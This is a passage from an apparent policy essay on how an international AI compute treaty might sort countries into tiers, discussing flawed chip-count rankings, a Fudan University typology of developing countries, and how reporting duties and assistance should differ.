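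A careless source would produce an even worse classification. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025), by the hosting company TRG Datacenters, lists South Korea at 5.1 million H100-equivalents, France at 2.4 million and China at only 400,000. The chart site Voronoi gives the same numbers for these countries and more than 23 million for the Emirates, from about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to equal 122 H100s, and the Emirates alone would exceed the world total of January 2026. The ranking evidently includes planned sites. Under a million-chip threshold, it would put France, South Korea and the Emirates in the heavier tier and China in the lighter one. A treaty therefore has to specify how inspectors count chips as well as the threshold.

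### Whether one lower tier is enough

Under any of these designs, the class with lighter obligations would be large and varied. The ten largest national markets account for 93 percent of AI-oriented data-centre capacity in a dataset that includes planned sites, according to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026). More than 180 other countries share the remaining 7 percent.

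Cai and Guan, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai, offer a way to divide the developing countries among them. They assess what a country can do, using indicators of infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions, and what its government wants from AI policy. Combining the two gives four main types:

| Type | What its members tend to do | Example | Government AI readiness rank | People online | Data centres of all kinds |
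|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | use AI for farming, health and public services | Kenya | 68 | 35% | 19 |
| Rule-balancing | keep flexible rules and coordinate with neighbours | Malaysia | 38 | 98% | 115 |
| Sovereignty-shaping | build their own computing capacity and rules | United Arab Emirates | 19 | 100% | 57 |
| External-embedding | adopt rules from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Cambodia | 118 | 68% | 10 |

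All four examples would be in the lighter tier of the frozen list. The core ban on hosting uninspected frontier training can be the same for all of them, but their reporting duties have to differ. A yearly declaration suits Cambodia, while Malaysia and the Emirates would need the fuller reports described above for hosts of foreign-owned chips. The lighter tier therefore needs at least two reporting classes.

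A treaty does not need four classes of country. Kenya and Cambodia differ in their approach to AI policy, but an inspector would check the same things in both. If duties depended on a government's policy goals, a country could also change its class by rewriting its national strategy. Cai and Guan did not design their types to assign treaty duties. They say that a classification reflects a country's policy at one moment, and they chose types over a ranking to avoid implying that every country is on the same path.

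Their indicators would also need improvement. Their table lists 198 data centres in Indonesia and 57 in the Emirates, but these counts don't measure how many AI chips the centres contain. Even for the United States, the report gives more than 5,400 data centres in one chapter and 4,438 in another, from different sources.

The typology is more useful for deciding who should get help. Cai and Guan recommend phased rules for countries with little capacity, and warn that the weakest may face compliance costs before they are able to innovate. Kenya, unlike the Emirates, could reasonably ask for money to staff an AI office. Chip counts would not reliably show which states need help. Switzerland has few chips and needs no help, while Kenya would have many chips and still need it if the Microsoft and G42 project went ahead at full size. A treaty should therefore base assistance on a separate test,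 such as income per head or the size of the national regulator, and let a state keep that assistance when its chip count moves it into the heavier tier.

Cai and Guan also leave out a "high capability" class because they think virtually no country in the Global South approaches "the United States or China" across the board. They therefore measure developing countries against China instead of classifying China as one of them. Two academics in Shanghai do not speak for the Chinese government, which elsewhere defends China's status as a developing country. But their report shows that a Chinese institution can group China with the United States when discussing AI capability, as all three designs do.
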